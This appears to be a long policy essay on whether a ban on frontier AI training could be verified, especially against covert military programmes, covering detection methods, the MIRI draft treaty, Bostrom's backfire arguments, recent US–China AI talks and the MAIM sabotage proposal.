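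At 140 megawatts, the site would use as much electricity as about 117,000 American households. It would need large transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, but there are few enough that inspectors could visit them all. This suggestion comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI.

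Inspectors can also use a known site's electricity consumption to set a rough upper limit on how much computing it has done. If a data centre declares 20,000 chips but uses enough power for 100,000, its operator would have to explain the difference.

### Combining several weak methods

Suppose investigators have five independent channels (supply records, satellite images, energy data, people who talk, and intelligence), and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden project in any one year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 67 per cent. Over two years, this rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that several methods can together have a high chance of finding a project even when each has a low chance on its own.

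Whether 67 or 89 per cent would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory. If detection means losing the gain and paying a penalty, a rational government cheats only when

probability of detection < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 67 per cent chance of detection deters a government only if the gain from cheating is less than about twice the penalty for being caught. An 89 per cent chance raises that limit to about eight times the penalty. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war might cheat anyway.

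The channels are unlikely to be independent, because a government that is good at hiding a building is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet. Suppose that half of all covert programmes are run carelessly and half carefully. Each channel has a 35 per cent chance per year of detecting a careless programme and a 5 per cent chance of detecting a careful one, so the average is still 20 per cent. The chance of finding a programme is then only 56 per cent within one year and 69 per cent within two. The second year adds much less than it would if the channels were independent, because the programmes still hidden after the first year are mostly the careful ones.

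False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one of 1,000 suspicious sites in one country is a secret AI project, and that a screening method flags 90 per cent of real projects and 5 per cent of innocent sites. It would probably flag the project, but also about 50 innocent sites, so each flagged site would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the project. The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so visiting every flagged site would take about two and a half years. In the meantime, a suspicious rival could respond to an unresolved alarm by starting its own programme.

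Smaller projects are harder to find. If each channel had only a 5 per cent chance per year of finding one, the five together would have a 23 per cent chance in one year and a 40 per cent chance in two. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months, with about a 10 per cent chance of being found in that time. Investigators would have more time if they started looking during construction, before the chips were running.

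### What published estimates suggest

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. Data centres of that size have unusual cooling equipment for their floor area. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, while only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as ordinary businesses.

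The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do much better, since they have better images and other sources. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

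Parshall instead estimates how many random visits inspectors would need to detect a training run split among many small sites in the United States, assuming they can trust data from the electricity grid and its meters. In one case, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 hidden sites, among roughly 235,000 businesses that use enough power to mask one. Each visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a hidden site. Inspectors would need about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 inspections a year.

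In the worst arrangement for inspectors, Parshall's figure rises to about 6,700 visits a year. Finding a run of 10²⁷ operations would take only about 800 visits a year, because it needs more equipment, which gives inspectors more to find. Finding a run of 10²⁵ would take about 40,000. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it, and exclude sites that generate their own power.

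Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded, and reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that private cheats can be caught, but weaker evidence that governments can be, because a government could control the power company and the growers did not.

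Even if satellites found a 140-megawatt military data centre, the images would not show whether it was training a new model or lawfully running an old one.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft has no military exemption. Each government would promise to obey the limits itself and to enforce them on everyone within its borders. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council.

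The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train older models further, which would close much of the loophole for tuning. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Separate rules would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, since both would let a project do more with less equipment.

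To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

Such strict control of chips is necessary because the limit on training is so low. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, and 10,000 in just over a day. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching such a run in progress, so they would have to find the chips first. For the same reason, a large undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

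The draft treaty relies mainly on the American and Chinese intelligence services to find covert state projects. Each government would run its own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. Governments would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or other remote monitoring. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a government continued a covert project anyway, the others could impose sanctions and eventually use sabotage or military force.

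A government could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. A day is far too short to empty a large data centre, and officials could inspect vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

But the council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own army. The host would also have to approve the individual inspectors. A veto would be suspicious and might push the other government towards leaving the agreement, but it would not reveal what was inside the building.

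### Checking what the chips are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Once inspectors know where the chips are, one way to check how the chips are used is to account for their computing time. The owner records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner must then show that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run.

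For example, 10,000 H100s provide about 88 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million of them. An owner who can explain 80 per cent of the chips' time has shown that the cluster didn't do such a run alone. But a run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 0.7 million chip-hours, so under the MIRI draft the owner would have to explain more than 99 per cent of the time. A higher limit would be much easier to verify, but it would allow more capable models.

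Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions need to send out little more than text. Slow connections between groups would therefore leave a site able to run existing models but bad at large training runs. Scher and Thiergart think this could work with small changes to existing equipment and without showing inspectors the owner's code.

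Most of the methods in the survey still need years of research. In the meantime, the survey suggests physical inspection, because an inspector with enough access can often make up for missing technology. This is reasonable for commercial data centres, but inspectors are least likely to get that access at military ones.

Research is harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a study which found that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the new methods behind two leading models. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so reaching the frontier would eventually require more chips.

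Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on research, including embedded auditors, automated code reviews, interviews and sting operations. Most work only on organisations inspectors already know about. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most useful against covert projects. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Covert projects would be harder to detect if AI systems took over most AI research. Today a covert project has to recruit from perhaps tens of thousands of experts worldwide, and any recruit might reveal it. A project that used AI systems as researchers would need more chips but far fewer people. Investigators would lose some of their best potential sources and depend more on finding the chips.

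### Why military sites are the hard case

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so two governments may fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to an arms race.

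In the 1990s the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons, which required access to sensitive government sites. Iraq complained that the inspectors were spying for its enemies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iraq had lied to the inspectors about its weapons, but its fear of spying had some basis.

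A military that is not secretly training banned models could still have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres. An inspector could learn where a building's power supply is vulnerable, which intelligence the army is analysing, or how good its cyber weapons are. The chips that run a permitted logistics model may also help to choose targets.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors need more access to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also closely integrated into the economy and the armed forces, that access reveals more about the rest of them. They place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control because it has both problems.

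A compute limit on all training would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would only need to know whether a large run was taking place. If the ban exempted the military, they might also have to determine the run's purpose, since the same run would be legal for an army but illegal for a company.

AI would remain just as integrated into the armed forces under the ban. The MIRI draft acknowledges that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. It would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but leaves the details to later negotiations. It also warns that other countries might think these arrangements unfair. In principle, chips at a site without adequate checks would have to stay switched off, but an army using them in a war would be very unlikely to agree.

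### Ways to inspect a secret site

Managed access means inspecting a sensitive site under rules that let the host hide what is irrelevant to the check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit inspectors to a set number of rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

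Random access could work well for a large training run, because the run would occupy so much of the building. Suppose a military data centre has 100 halls and 20 of them are training a banned model. Inspectors who chose ten halls at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of entering at least one of the 20. They would still need to recognise training without reading the army's data, perhaps from power use or network traffic.

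The INF Treaty used a less intrusive method at missile factories. Inspectors stayed outside the gates, where they could weigh large vehicles and x-ray some of them. At a data centre, they could similarly measure the electricity and network traffic entering and leaving. This would reveal less to a foreign army, but it would also be weaker evidence, because a training run, unlike a missile, doesn't have to leave through the gate.

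The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections of any site in a member country. Its rule on approval is almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected country can't block it alone. The host can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. This delay would hinder an inspection of a small laboratory much more than a count of 100,000 chips.

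Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to test samples there, but no government demanded an inspection in Russia. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The right may have deterred some cheating, but governments can't rely on a procedure they are all reluctant to start.

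American law weakens the right further. When Congress implemented the convention in 1998, it let the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States also kept a national security exclusion when it accepted stronger inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The United States would probably ask for a similar exclusion in an AI treaty, and China could then demand the same.

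Nuclear inspections have a gap for submarine fuel. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons normally have to let the IAEA account for all their nuclear material. But they may withdraw some of it from inspection for a military use that isn't a weapon, such as powering a submarine. The country has to tell the agency how much material it is withdrawing and promise not to put it in a bomb. The agency can't demand secret details of the submarine. Some naval reactors run on uranium that would also work in a weapon, and the agency may be unable to check that uranium for years.

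Australia started talks with the IAEA about such an arrangement after it agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. It plans to receive the reactors as sealed units and never refuel them. This makes diversion harder, because removing the uranium would require breaking open a reactor and putting the submarine out of service.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by letting each army keep a declared number of chips that inspectors never see. With 50,000 exempt H100s, an army could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, while with 1,000 it would need about eight years. A small allowance might therefore satisfy an army's need for secrecy without letting it train a frontier model, provided the treaty also limited upgrades to the chips. But even 1,000 chips would be too many under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, because they could reach 10²⁴ operations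 in less than a month.

### What a domestic ban lacks

If only one country banned frontier AI, its own officials would do all the inspecting, and they would have some advantages over foreign inspectors. An American agency could obtain utility data, chip sales records and search warrants, and it could send thousands of inspectors instead of 20 small teams. Parshall's estimates therefore fit a domestic ban best, and a company that tried to hide a frontier training run in the United States would probably fail.

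If the Pentagon ran the hidden programme, most of these advantages would depend on the president's cooperation. Most importantly, outside verification would add foreign inspectors who don't work for the president and whose own government wants them to find any cheating.

A treaty would also give other governments a list of large clusters to compare with their own intelligence. China would look for a secret American programme with or without a treaty. Without one, it would have little reason to tell Congress what it found, and might expand its own programme instead. Under a treaty, it could name the site and demand an explanation. Congress could get part of this benefit without a treaty by requiring the Pentagon to list its large clusters, including classified ones, and letting the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, check the list against manufacturers' sales records.

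The American public would not necessarily learn much from foreign inspection. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors report to the two governments on the council and protect the host's secrets. A citizen who suspected the Pentagon of hiding a programme would still depend on the Chinese government to make a complaint public, and would then have to decide whether to believe it.

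## What military development would mean for bans and for regulation

If a ban stops companies but an army keeps training frontier models, critics of bans can object in two ways. The futility argument is that the ban achieves nothing, because someone builds the dangerous systems regardless. The perversity argument is that the ban does harm, because it moves the work to people who will do it worse. The economist Albert Hirschman, who named these arguments in 1991, noticed that they are hard to reconcile, since a law that has no effect can't also do harm. Supporters of a ban answer both arguments by saying that a smaller and poorer state programme would be slower, so even an incomplete ban would delay dangerous systems.

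Bostrom makes versions of both arguments in a list of 14 ways that an AI pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Besides the national-security exemption, the list includes work that continues underground or in less cooperative states, covert cheating on a treaty, conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating, and a campaign that draws governments' attention to the strategic importance of AI. Bostrom gives no probabilities and doesn't present the list as a full policy analysis. The list is useful for finding problems with a particular bill, but it can't show that bans are bad overall.

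### Would someone build it anyway?

A ban would be futile only if a state were almost certain to continue development and would progress about as fast as the companies would have. Suppose there is a clear military exemption, and the chances that the state is willing and that it is able to continue are each 80 per cent. Multiplying the two still leaves a 36 per cent chance that it doesn't continue. A ban can also be useful even if some evade it, just as governments collect most of the tax they are owed despite some evasion.

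A ban could also help by reducing the number of developers. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 per cent. A single military project would have to be more than four times as risky as each company to match that. The companies' risks aren't independent, because they use similar methods, so the advantage is smaller.

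The argument that a ban would be futile is much stronger against a ban in only one country, because an American ban would leave Chinese companies free to continue. If a Chinese company built the banned AI first, it would hardly matter to the outcome whether the American military had defied the ban.

### Would the military do it worse?

Bostrom thinks that a national-security exemption could lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater risk of AI-assisted coups, and "perhaps less competent alignment efforts". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.)

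A military laboratory would probably build models better suited to destructive uses than a company would. It would train them on cyberattacks and weapons from the start, and it would leave out the restrictions that have kept Claude from doing some tasks for government users. But the difference is easy to exaggerate, because armed forces already buy models from companies, and a model that is very good at finding security holes is close to what companies already build for programmers.

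Oversight would almost certainly get worse. When a company releases a model, thousands of outsiders start looking for its faults within hours. Only cleared testers could examine a classified model, and most of them would work for the government developing it. The difference is smaller for models that companies use internally and never release, since outsiders can't test those either.

The most serious risk is a coup, because a ban would remove competition between AI companies as a safeguard. Leaders who want to seize power illegally normally need thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with them, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI that could run surveillance, plan operations and control drones would make those people less necessary. When several companies sell similar models, a coup's opponents can use them too. Under a ban that exempted the military, the executive would control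 the only models that were still improving. Competition is only a partial safeguard, since a government could demand the companies' best models in an emergency.

Bostrom is right to say "perhaps" about alignment. Most alignment researchers work for companies, universities or non-profits, and some would refuse to join a military project. Those who joined would get no outside criticism because their work would be secret, and under the Pentagon's AI strategy, moving too slowly already counts as more dangerous than imperfect alignment. But an army doesn't have to rush out a product to please investors, it guards secrets better than most companies, and its officers dislike weapons they can't control. Both sides could cite the American nuclear weapons programme, which had dozens of serious accidents but never an accidental nuclear explosion.

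### Is an exempt pause just a failed pause?

Some supporters of a pause reply that Bostrom's examples of exemptions, displacement and cheating only describe pauses that fail. They say that if military development continues, there has been no real pause, so these examples are not an argument against one. They also point out that a failed pause doesn't make racing ahead any safer.

This is a good reply to the claim that the military problem discredits every possible ban. It also implies that a bill should explicitly cover agencies and contractors.

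But Bostrom's list appears under the heading "Theory of second best", and the reply doesn't address what that means. Economists use the phrase for cases where one part of an ideal policy can't be achieved, and pursuing the other parts anyway can make things worse. Congress might never pass a ban that covers the Pentagon, but might well pass one that exempts it or doesn't mention it. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban has to consider both kinds.

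Suppose that a complete ban would be worth 10 and a ban with an exemption would be worth −5. If a successful campaign produces a complete ban with probability q, its expected value is

10q − 5(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is more than one third. The disagreement between Bostrom and the pause supporters is partly about q. It is also about whether a ban with an exemption really has a negative value, which depends on how much it would slow development down.

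The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's worry that campaigning for a pause intensifies the race. This objection was stronger a few years ago. Trump has now told the UN that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so campaigners are unlikely to alert many governments that hadn't already noticed its strategic importance.

### How much time a leaky ban buys

A simple model can show how much slower a state programme might be. Let T₀ be the number of years until a dangerous system arrives if the whole industry keeps working, and let s be the share of research input (money, compute and staff) that survives the ban. If the speed of progress is proportional to input raised to the power a, the new waiting time is

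T = T₀ ÷ sᵃ

The exponent a is below 1 if research has diminishing returns, for instance because many teams try the same ideas. With a = 0.5, a programme with a quarter of the input works at half the speed. The table shows the waiting time for a result that was four years away. All these values are invented.

| Share of research input that survives | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
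| 50% | 4.9 years | 5.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 25% | 6.1 years | 8.0 years | 12.1 years |
| 10% | 8.0 years | 12.6 years | 25.2 years |

In the middle column, a ban that leaves 10 per cent of the input causes a delay of 8.6 years. If the state absorbs enough of the industry to keep 50 per cent of the input, the delay is only 1.7 years. So what happens to the companies' staff and chips matters far more than whether the ban stops all military work.

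Which row is realistic depends mostly on how much the project relies on contractors. A $10 billion data centre is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026. But much of the companies' spending pays for running models for customers, so a state project's share of the research would be larger than its share of the spending. Ten per cent would be ambitious for a project staffed by the government itself, and 50 per cent would probably mean hiring whole companies.

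The model leaves out several factors that would change the length of the delay. Reorganising the work under government control would add a delay at the start. If the industry would have kept growing without the ban, the delay would be longer than the table shows, because state spending would fall further below what the companies would have spent. Discoveries from abroad would shorten the delay, as would AI systems that did much of the research.

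The state could also increase its effort later. If it kept 10 per cent of the input for three years, then raised that to 50 per cent after hearing rumours of a Chinese programme, it would get there after about 7.3 years instead of 12.6. A ban that looked very effective at first could lose much of its effect in one budget cycle.

Bostrom raises a related problem, usually called overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are illegal, developers could advance very suddenly once the pause ends. Supporters reply that a real pause would also restrict research on chips and algorithms. The MIRI draft does this, but a typical national bill aimed at companies' training runs would not.

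How long a ban in one country delays a given AI capability depends on when anyone in the world first reaches it. If American companies were four years away and Chinese companies were seven months behind them, the Chinese companies would take about 4.6 years at the same pace, 6.1 years at three-quarters of that pace and 9.2 years at half. All three are shorter than the 12.6 years that an American state programme would take with a tenth of the previous input. An American ban would therefore cause a long delay only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

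Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of these deaths. In his simplest calculation, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. When he lets safety research reduce the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years.

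These results count only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk slightly, as Bostrom argued in earlier work. On either view, a delay is worth much more if researchers use it to make AI safer. Under a ban, they could keep studying existing models, but newer and more dangerous ones might exist only inside a secret programme.

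### Where a ban stops helping

A ban can make a dangerous system less likely while making it more dangerous if it does arrive. The simplest way to compare these effects is to multiply the chance of reaching such a system by the chance of a catastrophe once someone has it. A ban reduces the total risk only if

P(military) × D(military) < P(companies) × D(companies)

where P is the chance of reaching the system within some period and D is the risk once there. Rearranged, military development has to be riskier than civilian development by a factor of P(companies) ÷ P(military) before the ban stops helping.

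The next table uses waiting times from the slowdown model with a = 0.5. It treats each one as the average wait, T, for a system that is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The chance that the system arrives within ten years is then 1 − e^(−10/T), multiplied by the chance that the state continues development at all. The table assumes that no foreign country is still developing frontier AI.

| Situation | Chance of a dangerous system within ten years | Ban stops helping if military work is riskier by a factor of |
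|---|---|---|
| Companies continue | 92% | – |
| State certain to continue, with 50% of the input | 83% | 1.1 |
| State certain to continue, with 10% | 55% | 1.7 |
| State 64% likely to continue, with 50% | 53% | 1.7 |
| State 64% likely to continue, with 10% | 35% | 2.6 |
| State 41% likely to continue, with 10% | 22% | 4.1 |

If the state takes over half the industry's research, military work even slightly more dangerous than the civilian work it replaces cancels the benefit of a ban. If the state might not continue the research and would have few resources for it, military work would have to be several times as dangerous to cancel that benefit.

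The risk should include coups as well as loss of control. Suppose company development carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI and a 2 per cent risk that someone uses it to seize power, while a military programme carries risks of 12 and 8 per cent. Treating the risks as separate and adding them gives 12 per cent for companies and 20 per cent for the military. The military risk is then about 1.7 times the company risk, which is almost exactly the ratio at which a ban stops helping if the state is certain to continue with a tenth of the input.

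Nobody has good evidence about how much riskier military development is than company development, but the ratio is limited because no risk can exceed 100 per cent. Someone who thinks company development has a 70 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe can consistently think military development is at most about 1.4 times as risky. For that person, most of the bans in the table help, however careless the military is. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, have even less reason to care about the difference.

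A person who puts the risk from companies at 2 per cent could easily think the risk from the military is five times higher. The perversity argument therefore matters most to people who think the companies are fairly safe, but they already had less reason to want a ban. The argument poses the most difficulty for people in between, who think the companies' work is risky enough to stop but that military development would be considerably worse.

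### Five policies on the same test

We can use the same multiplication to compare a ban with other policies, this time counting developers anywhere in the world. The figures below are guesses about the next ten years, and readers can replace them with better ones.

| Policy | Chance that anyone gets there | Risk once there | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | 90% | 10% | 9.0% |
| American ban on companies, with the state exempt | 85% | 12% | 10.2% |
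| American ban that also covers the state | 80% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Verified US–China ban | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| American licensing and testing of companies | 90% | 7% | 6.3% |
| American state monopoly | 88% | 11% | 9.7% |

An American ban that exempts the government is the worst option, because China would continue development and the remaining American work would become secret. A ban that also covered the government would avoid the secrecy but would not stop China. It would also be hard to keep in force, since every Chinese advance would give the Pentagon a new argument for repeal.

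A verified ban with China does best in the table, even with a system built by cheats counted as twice as risky as one built by companies. It would do better than licensing as long as the chance of successful cheating stayed below about 31 per cent. Bostrom warns that the controls needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Supporters of a pause reply that governments control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. This reply is reasonable for controls on large data centres, but less so for controls on small clusters or research.

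Under a state monopoly, the government would take over frontier development openly and by law. This would end the race between American companies, so the project could stop for safety tests without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Congress could also design its oversight in advance, which it couldn't do for a programme that had already developed under an exemption. But the coup risk would remain, and a rival country would probably see the monopoly as a bid for military dominance.

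Under licensing, a company needs approval to train or release a frontier model, usually after safety tests. In the table, licensing does better than an American ban that also covers the government if testing reduces the risk from 10 per cent to below about 8.9 per cent. That seems achievable if the tests are good and regulators can refuse a licence, but much less likely if companies only have to file reports.

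The main advantage of licensing over a ban, for limiting military AI development, is that it leaves the Pentagon's suppliers in business. An army that can buy a good model has little reason to train one, and even the dispute with Anthropic only led the Pentagon to buy from other companies. A ban would leave the Pentagon with only the more expensive option of training its own models.

This could change if licensing became very strict. If companies had to wait two years for approval while the army could train without a licence, the army would find it more attractive to build its own models. A company might also offer the Pentagon a model that had failed the civilian tests.

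Licensing can also leave military systems almost unregulated, especially if it copies the military exemption in the EU's AI Act. A company could put a model through every civilian test, then remove its restrictions, train it further on classified data and deliver the result to an intelligence agency. The agency could still learn something about the underlying model from the civilian tests, but not how the altered version behaves.

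A better licensing law would apply to any training run above a threshold, whoever the customer was, and would require testers with security clearances to examine military versions too. The testers could report to the congressional committees that already oversee secret programmes. This would reduce the military's advantages over civilian customers while letting it keep its suppliers. It would be easier to pass than a ban covering the Pentagon, because the armed forces would have to let testers check their models but wouldn't have to give anything up.

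### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The best policy in the table requires an agreement between the United States and China. Before Xi's state visit in September 2026, there was little sign that he or Trump wanted one. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes remarks, reported by Bloomberg, in which Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

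The visit still led the two governments to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both agreements for the Chinese side. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

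The American and Chinese governments didn't even settle what to call the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's statement, also quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses only the term "AI". The difference is small, but a treaty on superintelligence would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

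In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more useful agenda. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

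Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

The most specific result concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China reads the agreement the same way, it goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the agreement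 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The reported agreements concern military use. A country could put a human in charge of every missile and secretly train a superintelligence without breaking anything the two leaders are known to have agreed. None of the agreements includes inspections, a limit on compute or a list of data centres.

The talks could still help a later treaty. Shared testing methods would give the two governments a common way to recognise a dangerous model, which they would need before they could ban one. The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident in the other for an attack. But the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories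 needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this is unlikely to agree soon to stop development. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Sabotage instead of trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rival states could deter one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at AI dominance. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

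Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and could dominate them if it succeeds and keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and could use anything from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that voluntary pauses by companies can't change the military competition. Alongside MAIM, they propose controls to keep AI chips and weights away from terrorists, and more investment in each country's own chip manufacturing and military AI.

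Sabotage would change two terms in the rule for deciding whether to cheat. It would increase the penalty for being caught, because a government caught cheating could lose its data centre as well as face sanctions. It would also reduce the loss a government avoids by having its own programme, because a government that can wreck a rival's project has less need for its own.

The option of sabotage could change a state's best choice in the two-state game. When the expected harm from development was 4, a state that stopped while its rival continued got −8, and a state that joined the race got −5. Suppose the state that stopped can attempt sabotage, which works half the time and restores the payoff of 0 when it does. If the attempt itself lowers the payoff by 0.5, the state can expect 0.5 × (−8) − 0.5 = −4.5. This is better than −5, so it should stop even if it is sure that its rival won't.

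But the result depends on sabotage not starting a war. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of causing a war that lowered the state's payoff by 100, the expected payoff would fall by another 5, to −9.5. The state would then do better to join the race. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and neither would easily ignore a missile strike on its territory. Cyberattacks are less likely to cause a war, but also less likely to stop a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

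The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also flawed. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. MAIM requires a state to act before the dangerous system exists, based on intelligence about what a rival is training. Because there is no obvious point at which an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance, a government might strike too late, or bomb a data centre that was running a logistics model.

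Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise some of these dangers. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. These ideas are sensible, but they require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. MIRI's treaty also allows sabotage as a last resort, so the two plans differ mainly in whether governments agree on limits and inspections first.

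The threat could also lead states to hide their projects. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons effort into a secret programme with far more money and staff, and outsiders discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A state that feared sabotage might bury its data centres or divide the work among many smaller ones. A ban with a military exemption would make the problem worse, because the exempt project would be the country's only frontier programme and therefore its rivals' obvious target.
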